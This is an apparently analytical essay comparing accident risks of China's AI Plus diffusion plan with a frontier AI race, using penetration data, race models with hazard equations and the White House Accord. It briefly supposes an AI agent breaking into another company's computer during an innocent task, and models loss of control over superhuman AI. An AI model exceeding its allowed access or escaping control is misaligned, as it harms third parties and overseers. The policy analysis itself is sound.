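# Accident risks of broad state-driven AI deployment compared with a race at the frontier

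## Two national strategies for AI, and what counts as an accident

Governments promote artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways. They can help firms, hospitals, schools and public offices use existing systems, or they can help developers build systems more capable than any that exist. Most large economies do some of both, but money, computing power and skilled people are scarce, and the balance varies by country. A government follows a *diffusion strategy* when it puts spreading existing AI through its economy and administration ahead of leading in capability. A *frontier race* is a competition among developers or states to reach the next level of AI capability first, and a *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. China has the best-documented diffusion strategy, and the best-documented frontier race is among companies in the United States.

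There is some reason to expect broad deployment and a frontier race to cause different accidents. When a government puts a moderately capable model into thousands of hospitals and offices, the model has many chances to fail, mostly in familiar ways. When a laboratory trains a model with abilities nobody has yet measured, few copies are in use, but there is also little experience of how they go wrong. No study has directly compared the two strategies, so whether real accidents follow this pattern remains an open question. The relevant evidence comes from mathematical models, the accident records of older technologies, trials, official inquiries and incident reports. Interpreting it requires being clear about what each strategy involves in practice and which harms count as accidents.

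### China's AI Plus plan

In August 2025 the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, issued its Opinions on the "Artificial Intelligence+" initiative, usually known in English as AI Plus. The document covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance, and global cooperation. Uses within these fields include crop breeding, medical diagnosis, teaching, tendering for public contracts, disaster warning and companionship for the elderly. The document calls for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart terminals and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Smart terminals include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots and wearable devices. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself with access to tools, files or accounts.

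In *state-driven deployment*, the government pushes adoption through targets, mandates, subsidies or procurement instead of leaving it to users' own demand. In China, this push works indirectly. Matt Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, describes China's national AI plans as one half of a "call-and-response". The leadership signals a priority, and local officials, state firms and investors respond with whatever projects they can find, because officials who advance the priority can expect better performance marks and faster promotion. After the national AI plan of 2017, a district branch of the Beijing police spent 2.75 million yuan on software for tracking people on camera, and a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund. Sheehan thinks many such projects were clearly wasteful individually, but that the campaigns sped up the industry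 as a whole.

He also says that a plan of this rank gives officials political cover to experiment with less fear of punishment if they fail. The State Council's text calls for better systems of "trial-and-error and fault tolerance" in AI applications. Officials who feel safe may try riskier things, but they may also be more willing to admit that something went wrong. The text also calls for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and lists opaque models, hallucinations (false output that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic bias as dangers to prevent.

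The plan has spread from the central government to ministries and provinces. The industry ministry (MIIT) and its partner agencies apply it to manufacturing in *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*. Another plan, for the software industry, aims to put advanced AI coding tools into more than 20,000 major software firms by 2028, according to *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (闫, 2026). Hao Chen says in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen, co-author of "China's Diffusion-Forward AI Strategy"* that the manufacturing targets extend to individual production processes in shipbuilding, steel and textiles.

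Chen and Meg Rithmire, both at Harvard, call China's approach "diffusion-forward". *The AI Race Goes Global*, from the HBS AI Institute, summarises their account, in which the Chinese state is an investor as well as a regulator. More than 2,000 government guidance funds put public capital into strategic industries. The city of Liuzhou, for example, invested 200 million yuan in the robot maker UBTECH to bring it into the local car supply chain. UBTECH's plant there reportedly built the first 1,000 robots of a new humanoid model between June and December 2025.

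Chen and Rithmire contrast this with an American approach that grew out of a service economy, private capital and a preoccupation with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at nearly all intellectual work. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati likewise contrasts Chinese applications with the billions that the United States is putting into superintelligence. American companies run most of the race to superintelligence, so no single government plan defines it the way AI Plus defines the Chinese effort.

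AI Plus may not deliver what it promises. Sheehan, writing in the autumn of 2025, leaned towards doubt because local governments were short of cash, private investment in Chinese AI companies had fallen from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024, and fitting AI into a factory's workflow is much harder than connecting a restaurant to a payment app. If the strategy fails to spread AI, it will cause few accidents of use.

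### What a penetration rate measures

China's planning commission, the National Development and Reform Commission, coordinates AI Plus and reports rapid success. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), published on 1 December, cites commission data that put the overall penetration of AI in key industries at more than 80%. *我国人工智能相关产业今年增速将超30%* (朱 and 张, 2026), by two state television reporters, had already relayed the same figure from a commission briefing on 7 July. Neither report explains which industries are "key", whether the 80% refers to firms, factories or tasks, or how much use is enough to count.

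The gap in definition matters because a *penetration rate* measures only the share of people, firms or devices that use a technology at all. It doesn't measure *adoption intensity*, which is how much they use it and for how much of their work. Suppose two hospitals each treat 100,000 cases a year, and one uses an AI model for 1% of its cases while the other uses it for 60%. A ministry that counts hospitals using AI will report a penetration rate of 100%, but the model could harm a patient on 1,000 occasions a year in the first hospital and 60,000 in the second.

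The number of such occasions is the *exposure*, and the *accident rate* is accidents divided by exposure. If the model did harm in one case out of every 2,000, the light user would have about one accident every two years and the heavy user would have thirty a year, even though a penetration rate counts both hospitals the same way.

The 80% figure seems to be a loose measure, given other official numbers. In March 2026, the industry minister said that just over 30% of large industrial enterprises had adopted AI by the end of 2025, as RTHK's *AI 'is now at the core of China's industrial strategy'* (2026) reported. It looks much more likely that the two figures count different things than that adoption more than doubled in about half a year. For instance, an industry might count as penetrated once some of its leading firms have one application running.

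The targets for 2027 and 2030 have the same problem. Sheehan asked several people, some of them Chinese specialists in law and policy, whether the 70% and 90% apply to the six fields or to the whole economy. Their answers varied, and most said the text is unclear. He concluded that nobody could measure the targets anyway and that they are "more gestural than actual". Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy* takes the 70% as a share of people in China. Read literally, the sentence refers to devices and agents. Routine upgrades could largely meet a device target, since the July briefing forecast that AI phones and computers would outsell ordinary ones in 2026. Someone who replaced an old phone with an AI phone would count toward the target even if they never used its AI functions.

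A vague target can still change behaviour. The United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney notes that there is no guidance on how to measure the target, but adds that the tight deadline gives institutions across China a reason to start AI projects quickly. These projects may have little substance. When local governments and state firms rushed to install models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in early 2025, a Chinese think tank counted 72 provincial and city governments that had "fully deployed" them by March. ChinAI's *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, draws on a Chinese journalist's interviews with vendors and reports that many of these buyers had bought a ready-made machine with the model installed, largely so they could announce it. Only one leading vendor reported any repeat sale, of two machines to a research institute.

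Ding's evidence is from mid-2025, and use has surely grown since. But in November 2026 a government researcher, Yang Chao, still saw obstacles to large-scale use in manufacturing. In China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026), he said the main ones were strict demands on data and reliability, the variety of production settings, and cost. He did not blame the models. At a press conference that month, a planning official said more than 10,000 advanced smart factories were widely using AI for inspection, monitoring and fault diagnosis. These statements are consistent if a minority of sites use AI heavily and the rest barely use it. In that case, most of the exposure, and most of the accidents, would be in a small part of the 80%.

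Direct measures of intensity exist for consumers. The research firm QuestMobile counted 499 million monthly users of dedicated AI apps in China in May 2026 (TechNode, 2026). On average, they opened the apps 92.7 times a month and spent 183 minutes in them, or about two minutes a visit and six minutes a day. Most of that use is probably simple. According to official survey figures in *Students, SMEs fuel surge in AI usage* (Cao, 2026), 457 million of China's 602 million users of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) asked it questions as of the end of 2025, and 184 million used it as a personal assistant. QuestMobile's count leaves out the AI that phone makers build into their devices, and neither source covers AI use in hospital record systems or on production lines, where a failure could do more harm.

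### How far the contrast holds

The United States government also orders its staff to use AI, at least in the armed forces. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial models. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told every member to log in and work AI into daily routines immediately. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to...*, the launch was so abrupt that a senior army official's office wondered whether the pop-up announcing it came from hackers.

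A strategy memorandum followed on 9 January 2026. In it, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, set out to become an "AI-first" force and to treat adoption rates as "decisive variables". Hegseth told his staff to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system's behavior matches what people want from it. A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that is not in statute, and the barriers covered by the memo include testing and certification. Air University, an Air Force institution, reports that Hegseth promised a "wartime approach" to people and policies that stand in the way.

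Use rose from 80,000 people in December to 1.5 million by June, according to the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael (DefenseScoop, 2026). In April, DefenseScoop (2026) had reported that staff had already built 100,000 AI agents on the platform. Here too, the share of staff counted as users depends on the workforce total chosen. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, divided the 1.5 million users by 3.5 million employees and got 43%. By the end of August, the department was claiming 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million, or 57%. With Rogelberg's workforce total, that share would be 49%, so more than half of the apparent rise comes from the change of denominator.

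Civilian agencies have adopted AI less evenly. Google and other companies signed agreements in 2025 to sell their tools to federal agencies at a discount, and the government disclosed more than 3,600 active or planned uses of AI that year, 70% more than the year before. But five large agencies accounted for more than half of the uses reported over three years, while eleven small ones reported 2% of the 2025 total, according to a Brookings Institution analysis cited by Rogelberg.

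The Pentagon memo resembles AI Plus, but it covers newer models. Sheehan describes AI Plus as a plan for using roughly today's AI, whereas Hegseth wants his staff to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying them. The Pentagon's policy therefore gives a workforce of about three million the models that people have had the least time to understand. Neither a pure diffusion strategy nor a race confined to laboratories would expose so many people to such unfamiliar systems.

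China is also working at the frontier. AI Plus calls for research into new model architectures, better AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. Scott Singer, in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, calls 2025 the year China emerged as a frontier AI power, and cites Moonshot's Kimi model as a match for leading American models on some tests. Chinese laboratories have less computing power than they would like, but Graylin, in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, judges that the shortage has become "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Huawei has designed a cluster that links up to 8,192 of its own chips into a single logical computer. Sheehan reports that some analysts suspect the public talk of applications hides a larger effort to reach AGI. He does not rule this out, but thinks the party's biggest push for scarce money, chips and talent is a fair sign of its priorities.

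The two aims also support each other. A Carnegie Endowment study (2025) divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four phases, from loose support through a crackdown on technology companies and back to growth. It dates the latest phase from DeepSeek's breakthrough in model capability, which then sped up adoption across the country. In his interview, Chen says he does not see AGI and diffusion as contradictory and expects progress in each to help the other. He claims only that capability does not automatically lead to use.

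Surveys don't clearly show that people in China use generative AI more than people in the United States do, as one would expect if China were simply the country that uses AI and the United States the one that invents it. Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) reports that 42.8% of people in China used generative AI in December 2025. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) found 54.6% for the United States. But the American figure covers adults aged 18 to 64, while the Chinese one divides 602 million users by the entire population, including small children and the very old. Divided by China's 1.125 billion internet users, the same 602 million come to 53.5%, which is close to the American figure but still not the same measure.

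Adoption estimates depend on how use is measured as much as on the denominator. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* describes the United States as the leader in frontier models but ranks it 24th in the world for use, at 28.3% of working-age people. That is about half of what Bick and colleagues found for a similar group in the same months. Their survey counts anyone who reports using generative AI at work or outside it, so occasional users count as much as people who work with it all day. The American share has kept rising, reaching 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026 in the quarterly series that Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) publish as *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*.

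The contrast between the two countries is no clearer among businesses. Rogelberg cites a Census Bureau survey in which 19.5% of American firms used AI in May 2026, as did 36.1% of establishments with more than 250 employees. The Chinese minister's figure for large industrial enterprises, just over 30%, is close to the American figure for large establishments.

The two strategies differ in emphasis. The Chinese leadership directs its largest campaign at applications and judges officials partly by the response to it. In the United States, companies set the pace at the frontier, and the government presses hard for adoption in its own departments. Both countries spread known systems widely and push systems past known limits, so comparing only their national accident totals would be misleading. It makes more sense to compare the two activities, wherever they take place.

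### Accidents, misuse and social disruption

An *accident* is unintended harm from developing or using an AI system. For example, it is an accident if a diagnostic model misses a tumour and the doctor relies on it. If a fraudster uses a model to write scam letters, the harm is intended and counts as misuse. If an insurer installs a model that handles claims correctly and then dismisses its clerks, the job losses are not an accident but a social effect of the technology working as planned.

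Harm counts as an accident if no person intended it. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computer while pursuing an innocent task, and no person wanted the break-in, it is an accident even if the agent's behaviour looks purposeful. An accident can also be foreseen. Officials who follow Hegseth's instruction and field a system they know is imperfectly aligned accept a risk of harm without aiming at it, so any resulting harm is still an accident, though possibly a negligent one.

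Some harms are partly deliberate and partly accidental. Rogelberg reports that, according to court documents, the US government's efficiency unit, DOGE, used ChatGPT to find federal grants connected with diversity programmes, and cancelled $350,000 that a museum was to spend on heating and ventilation. Cutting diversity grants was deliberate policy. If the heating grant had nothing to do with diversity, its cancellation also resulted from a classification error that a person failed to catch, and that part of the harm was accidental.

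Singer's warning about China's plan shows why the boundaries of "accident" matter, because its title suggests an argument about accidents but he is mainly concerned with jobs. If AI takes the jobs that science and engineering graduates expected, the government will face a new source of instability, and each point of growth from AI may bring a matching amount of social disruption. He also worries that students entering university will find their field transformed by the time they graduate. These problems could arise without any system failing, and he thinks they may get worse the better the plan works. Singer does mention that experts working with a Chinese standards body have discussed other dangers. One is terrorists' use of *open-weight models*, whose published parameters let anyone run them and which the developer cannot recall; this is misuse rather than an accident. The experts are also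 concerned about people's emotional dependence on AI companions, which is harder to classify. It is an accident if an app made to comfort people leaves some of them worse off, but closer to a social effect if the company relies on their dependence to make money.

Unemployment may well be the largest harm of rapid diffusion. It belongs in an overall judgement of the two strategies, but counting it as an accident would make a diffusion strategy look accident-prone where its technology worked best.

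A simple count of accidents would treat a wrong tax letter the same as a failed power grid. Six features allow a better comparison. Frequency is the number of accidents in a given period. It depends on how much a country uses AI as well as on the accident rate, so one country can have more accidents than another even if each use of AI there is safer. Severity is the harm that a single accident does. Rare disasters may do more harm than thousands of small errors, yet be missing from any record that covers only a few years.

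Correlation describes whether failures happen separately or together. If a thousand clinics each used a different model, their mistakes would mostly affect different patients at different times, but if they all use the same one, a single flaw can affect every clinic on the same day. A *correlated failure* is one in which many users fail at once because they depend on the same component or model. Detectability is how soon, if ever, someone notices a failure. People notice right away when a robot drops an engine block, but a screening tool that wrongly rejects one applicant in two hundred may run for years without anyone noticing, which keeps the official accident count low. A low count can therefore mean either that accidents are rare or that they go undetected.

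Reversibility depends on whether people can repair the harm and whether they can withdraw the system. A benefits office can repay money it wrongly withheld, but its claimants will still have gone months without it. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but copies of an open-weight model stay in circulation after its flaws become known.

It also matters who is harmed. An office worker who relies on a chatbot's bad summary had some say in using it, but a patient, a prisoner or a pedestrian harmed by an AI system usually did not. An accident with a sufficiently capable model could also harm people in countries that had no say in its development. The people harmed may also have little power to stop it. Chen observes that many workers in China's leading AI cities are migrants without local household registration, and that local officials have no formal political responsibility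 for them. He gives this as one reason why local AI policy hardly addresses job losses. Officials might be just as slow to respond if a factory robot injured a migrant worker.

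## Models of a race between developers

Nobody has yet raced all the way to superhuman AI, so researchers have no accident record to study and have instead tried to work out the danger from developers' incentives. They specify what each developer wants and can choose, then calculate how fast it would go and how much care it would take. The resulting probabilities are only as reliable as the assumptions, but the calculations can show which features of a race make it dangerous. One recent model also separates the danger of having a powerful system from the danger of building the next one, which is close to the difference between broad deployment and a frontier race.

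### Why competitors skimp on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

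Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it. The cut also makes its AI more likely to fail, but this only matters if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. Teams stop cutting safety when the expected gain, εse/μ, equals the expected loss, ε/n. This gives s = μ/(en), or total safety if μ is at least en.

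Teams therefore take fewer precautions when they dislike each other more, and when skill matters less compared with risk-taking. They also take fewer when more teams compete, because each team is then likely to lose and has less reason to worry about flaws in an AI it may never build. If e = 1 and μ = 2, two teams take full precautions, but five teams choose s = 0.4 and face a 60% chance of disaster.

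Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information adds to the danger. In the same two-team example, the formulas give no chance of disaster when neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, 33% when each team knows its own capability, and 42% when all capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners on safety, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. Extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

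Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) later modelled races between states in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* and found, in contrast, that public information is less risky than private information. States that can see each other's capabilities may drastically reduce safety if they find they are close, but they may also compete less if they find they are far apart. So whether governments should want rivals to see each other's progress depends on details of the model that nobody has measured.

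In Armstrong and colleagues' model, all the danger comes at the moment the winner finishes its AI. Nobody uses a weaker system before then, so the model can't be used to compare the risk of building AI with the risk of using it.

### State hazard and step hazard

Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) spreads the danger over time. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies a "takeoff period" that starts with an AI able to automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. An index of capability, F, runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The hazard, λ, is the monthly rate at which a catastrophic failure or loss of control occurs, given that none has occurred yet:

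λ = [h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]·e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the *state hazard*, the danger per month of having a model of capability F in use. The term k(F)·dF/dt is the *step hazard*, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. dF/dt is the speed at which capability rises and k(F) is the danger per unit of capability gained, so the step hazard is zero when a lab stops advancing capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and the factor e^(−S) reduces both hazards. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts both hazards from then on to about 36% of what they would otherwise have been.

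The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%.

In the equation, if safety knowledge is the same, a lab's speed does not change the total step hazard of getting from one capability level to the next. A faster lab has a higher step hazard each month, but for fewer months. State hazard, however, builds up with time, so a lab that moves at half the speed spends twice as long at each level and incurs twice the state hazard. Slowing down therefore reduces risk only if safety researchers learn enough in the extra months to make up for the longer exposure.

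In Gan's baseline, slowing down from racing speed reduces risk overall. One more month of delay lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.108 through added knowledge and raises it by about 0.026 through added exposure. If the takeoff period lasts nine months instead of eighteen, the same total danger is concentrated in fewer months, and the increase from exposure rises to 0.064. If safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down would add risk at every speed. It would also add risk if there were no step hazard and the state hazard were the same at every level of capability, because knowledge would grow over time regardless of the lab's speed, and a slower lab would spend more months in danger.

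The risk also depends on when a lab slows down. In Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the monthly hazard on the full-speed path rises from 0.0047 at the start of the takeoff period to 1.20 at the finish, which is equivalent to about a 70% chance of catastrophe in a single month. Pausing for a year at the start adds only 0.018 to cumulative hazard. With the same figures, pausing for a year just before the end would add about 4.5, making catastrophe almost certain. The second result is partly an artefact of counting no danger after the finish, which Gan does on the assumption that a superhuman AI still under control could help align its successors. If that assumption is doubtful, there is less reason to hurry through the last stretch.

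### How much danger the race adds

Gan's model has three labs, each with its own chips. Each lab chooses a constant share of its computing power for capability research, spends 5% on safety research and leaves the rest for customers. A lab that finishes early is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a year's lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all three, but each lab counts only its own loss.

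Under a single rule for the whole industry, another month of delay would be justified if it lowered cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, the monthly rate at which the labs discount the future. A racing lab accepts the delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, which is 33 times as much. Of the difference, 0.005 arises because the lab ignores the other labs' losses, and about 0.075 because it is competing for the prize.

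The labs therefore put 50% of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximises their joint payoff, capability research falls to 0.06% of computing power, the takeoff period lasts 69 months and the probability of catastrophe falls to about 6%. It's hard to imagine an industry or a government accepting a delay of more than four years. If the rule can delay the finish by no more than twelve months, the probability is still 47%.

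The 75% is an assumption. Gan took it, along with the 18 months, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose that pace. Only the effect of a common rule comes out of the calculation. Gan also ran the model with a lower assumed probability, and separately with more safety research:

| Assumed probability at full speed | Share of computing power for safety | Catastrophe probability, racing | Catastrophe probability, common rule |
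|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 75% | 25% | 53.6% | 4.1% |
| 25% | 5% | 25% | 3.8% |

The benefit of the rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21 when the assumed danger falls from 75% to 25%. The race also accounts for less of the gap between racing and the common rule. At 75%, removing the prize for speed closes 91% of that gap, but only 39% if each lab already counts the full hazard of its own research. At 25%, the two figures are 69% and 20%. If the assumed danger is below about 12%, no race can produce the pace that Gan assumes, because labs would go faster than that even without a prize. I am more confident in the direction of his result, that rivals go faster than they would under a common rule, than in any of the percentages.

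The number of labs affects the risk in Gan's model, as it did in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. In Gan's baseline, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two labs and 81% with four or five.

Publishing research would change labs' incentives without any limit on speed. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from one shared frontier. A lab that did more research would advance its rivals as much as itself, so no lab could get ahead and the contest would disappear. Each lab's share of the common progress would also match its share of the common danger, so it would weigh the two as the whole industry would and slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan treats this as an ideal case. In practice, a lab that publishes late keeps a head start, some research stays private, and foreign rivals can read what domestic labs publish. Releasing an open-weight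 model falls well short of the ideal, since others get the finished model without necessarily learning how its developer made it.

### A country that stops at today's capability

In Gan's equation, dF/dt is zero for a country that stops at today's capability and concentrates on using the models it has. That country faces no step hazard, but it faces the state hazard, h(F)·e^(−S), for as long as it uses those models. A country in a frontier race faces both hazards, and its state hazard rises as its models improve.

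Gan doesn't calculate the risk of stopping permanently, but his figures can be used to estimate it. At the start of the takeoff period, half of the monthly hazard of 0.0047 is state hazard. If the country stopped there and continued its safety research, the hazard would shrink over time, and the probability of catastrophe would stay below 3% however long the country waited. If it also stopped learning about safety, the hazard would stay constant, and the probability of catastrophe would reach about 25% over ten years. On these figures, a diffusion strategy looks much safer than a race if safety research continues. The models now in Chinese hospitals and factories are probably less capable than those at Gan's starting point, which should make their state hazard lower still, though his equation has no values for them.

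By analogy with Gan's model, a country that left the race would stop adding to the danger but would still be exposed to other countries' step hazard. In the model, a catastrophe at one lab destroys everyone's stake. If one of the three labs cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe is still 57%.

There are stronger reasons not to treat the comparison as an estimate of accidents. Gan's hazard is loss of control over systems close to or beyond the best human experts, so it excludes accidents such as a missed tumour or a wrong benefit decision. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months of an 18-month race. State hazard also depends on how capable a model is and how much people know about safety, not on how widely the model is used. The equation has no term for exposure or correlated failure, so a model used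 in one hospital has the same h(F) as a model used in ten thousand.

Customer services have no effect on the labs' payoffs either. Under the common rule, research takes 0.06% of computing power and safety takes 5%, so about 95% goes to serving customers. This allocation is close to an extreme diffusion strategy, but Gan counts neither the benefits of that use nor any accidents it causes. The low risk he finds under a common rule therefore does not show that mass deployment is safe.

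The distinction between state and step hazard is still useful for ordinary accidents if the state hazard grows with exposure and the steps include more than training. A tax office takes a step when it replaces one model with another, because its staff don't yet know how the new model fails, even if other offices have used it for a year. A government that hurries each new model into use, as the Pentagon does, takes many such steps without training any models.

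### Rivals that can watch each other

In Gan's model, each lab picks a research share and keeps to it whatever happens. Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia let firms respond to their rivals. They wrote two papers, with opposite assumptions about whether stopping ends the danger.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that the hazard comes from developing a technology, not from using it, so all of it is step hazard in Gan's terms. Once both firms stop developing, they can keep earning money from what they have built with no further risk of disaster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which followed two months later, makes the hazard depend on how far the most capable model is ahead of a steadily rising safety threshold. This is all state hazard, and it continues through a pause until safety catches up. In both papers, only the most capable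 firm's technology creates danger, so a country that deploys models widely but stays behind the frontier adds no risk. This result depends on the papers' scope, which excludes accidents in everyday use.

Voluntary restraint has better prospects in the September paper's model than in Gan's. Firms race when the hazard is low compared with the profit from advancing. At intermediate levels, they may either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other. When the hazard is high enough, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, because even a leader whose rival never slows down gains by holding back briefly. In Gan's model, labs race towards a 75% chance of catastrophe. The papers measure danger and profit differently, so it isn't clear which of these cases Gan's scenario would fall into. They differ on whether restraint needs an outside rule, which depends largely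 on whether rivals can see and respond to each other's moves.

Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can keep a stronger model private can build a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate hazard levels, pacing therefore survives only if new capabilities become public quickly enough. In *Racing to Ruin*, both firms may race until disaster is certain if news of a rival's stop travels very slowly, or if each thinks the other is likely to be a type that never stops. With a moderate level of trust, however, faster news can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. Armstrong and colleagues saw information mainly as a reason to cut corners in a close race, while Fudenberg and Koh show that it also lets one firm check that another has slowed down.

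*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk rises. Gan also finds more danger with more labs, but in his model each lab adds its own computing power. If each lab also adds its own hazard, individual labs may slow down while the total risk still grows.

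Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article from the University of Chicago's Harris policy school (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Extra resources always speed up the race, but they make it safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. Limits on computing power can therefore make the race more dangerous in a small industry.

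These authors are more optimistic than Gan about the effect of one firm's restraint. If a company can credibly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, they expect its competitors to slow down too. They also see a role for a government project that puts safety ahead of speed. On that view, a state could make a race less dangerous by taking part in it, an approach that differs from both a pure diffusion strategy and a national push for first place.

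### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, after a run of safety failures at AI developers, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies: the chipmaker Nvidia and the AI developers Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. According to Gan, the accord has four layers of control: each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor, and give an independent board committee oversight of the results. The one-page text contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary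 safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

Gan argues that the Accord will not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed. Each lab still chooses its own research share and gains as much as before from finishing early. Audits could lead labs to do more safety research, but safer labs would have less reason to hold back. If every lab had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, racing labs would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, all that remained. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%, or to 4.1% if a common rule on research also applied. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel roughly 26% to 34% of the gain.

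A fall of 21 percentage points would still be a large benefit from a one-page agreement, though the Accord doesn't require labs to spend five times as much on safety. Gan's model also includes little about how well auditors would do their work, and it leaves out one way they might slow the race. If Fudenberg and Koh are right that hidden capabilities undermine restraint, auditors who quickly revealed each lab's internal progress to the others could make mutual pacing easier to sustain. The Accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, but it commits them to meet regularly to set safety standards, so this benefit may depend largely on what they tell each other at those meetings.

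All six signatories of the Accord are American. Even if Congress turned the four layers into law and added a speed limit, developers in China and elsewhere could continue at full speed. Gan's model leaves out this foreign competition because it includes only three domestic labs. The Accord also does little for people who use AI in public services. Basu reports that on the day of the signing, Trump opened America.gov, an AI-powered entrance to federal services. None of these models includes deployment accidents, such as the site sending someone to the wrong benefit programme.

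## How accidents arise when one technology is used widely

The race models leave out exposure, and exposure is what a diffusion strategy increases most. A simple formula puts it back:

expected harm = exposure × accident rate × severity

Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to decide 10 million claims a year, and the model wrongly refuses one in 5,000. Each wrongful refusal costs the claimant $300 before someone corrects it, so the severity, or average harm per accident, is $300. The agency can expect 2,000 wrongful refusals and $600,000 of harm a year. If it uses the model for twice as many claims and nothing else changes, the expected harm doubles.

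A single laboratory experiment with a one-in-10,000 chance of doing $6 billion of damage has an expected harm of $600,000, the same as the agency's in a year. The agency will cause roughly that much damage every year, while the experiment will almost certainly cause none. A few years of records would therefore make the agency look much more dangerous.

The accident rate may also change as exposure grows. The offices that volunteer first probably have the best data and the keenest staff, so a mandate that brings in everyone else could raise the rate, though practice could lower it. The formula also includes only accidents that involve AI, so a country could report more of them every year even as its citizens suffered fewer accidents overall. If the agency's clerks used to wrongly refuse one claim in 2,000, they made 5,000 such mistakes a year, and the model has prevented 3,000 of them.

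### How long a fault stays hidden

A fault does damage from the day a system goes into use until somebody finds and stops it. Suppose a system meant for 10,000 sites has a fault that takes six months to discover. If the rollout has reached 80% of sites by then, 8,000 sites have the fault. If it has reached 5%, 500 do. If both rollouts grow steadily from zero, the total time in use also differs by a factor of 16, with 24,000 site-months in the first case and 1,500 in the second.

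That comparison somewhat overstates the harm from the fast rollout, because more users have more chances to notice a problem. Suppose instead that users discover the problem after 1,500 site-months of use, however quickly those accumulate. The slow rollout still takes six months to reach that total, but the fast one takes six weeks and has 2,000 sites running by then. Both have done the same damage at the point of discovery, although the fast one leaves four times as many sites to repair. If officials need another month to withdraw the system and installation continues in the meantime, the fast rollout causes about twice as much total damage. In this example, the fast rollout therefore does between two and sixteen times as much harm, depending on whether discovery requires a set amount of use or a set amount of time.

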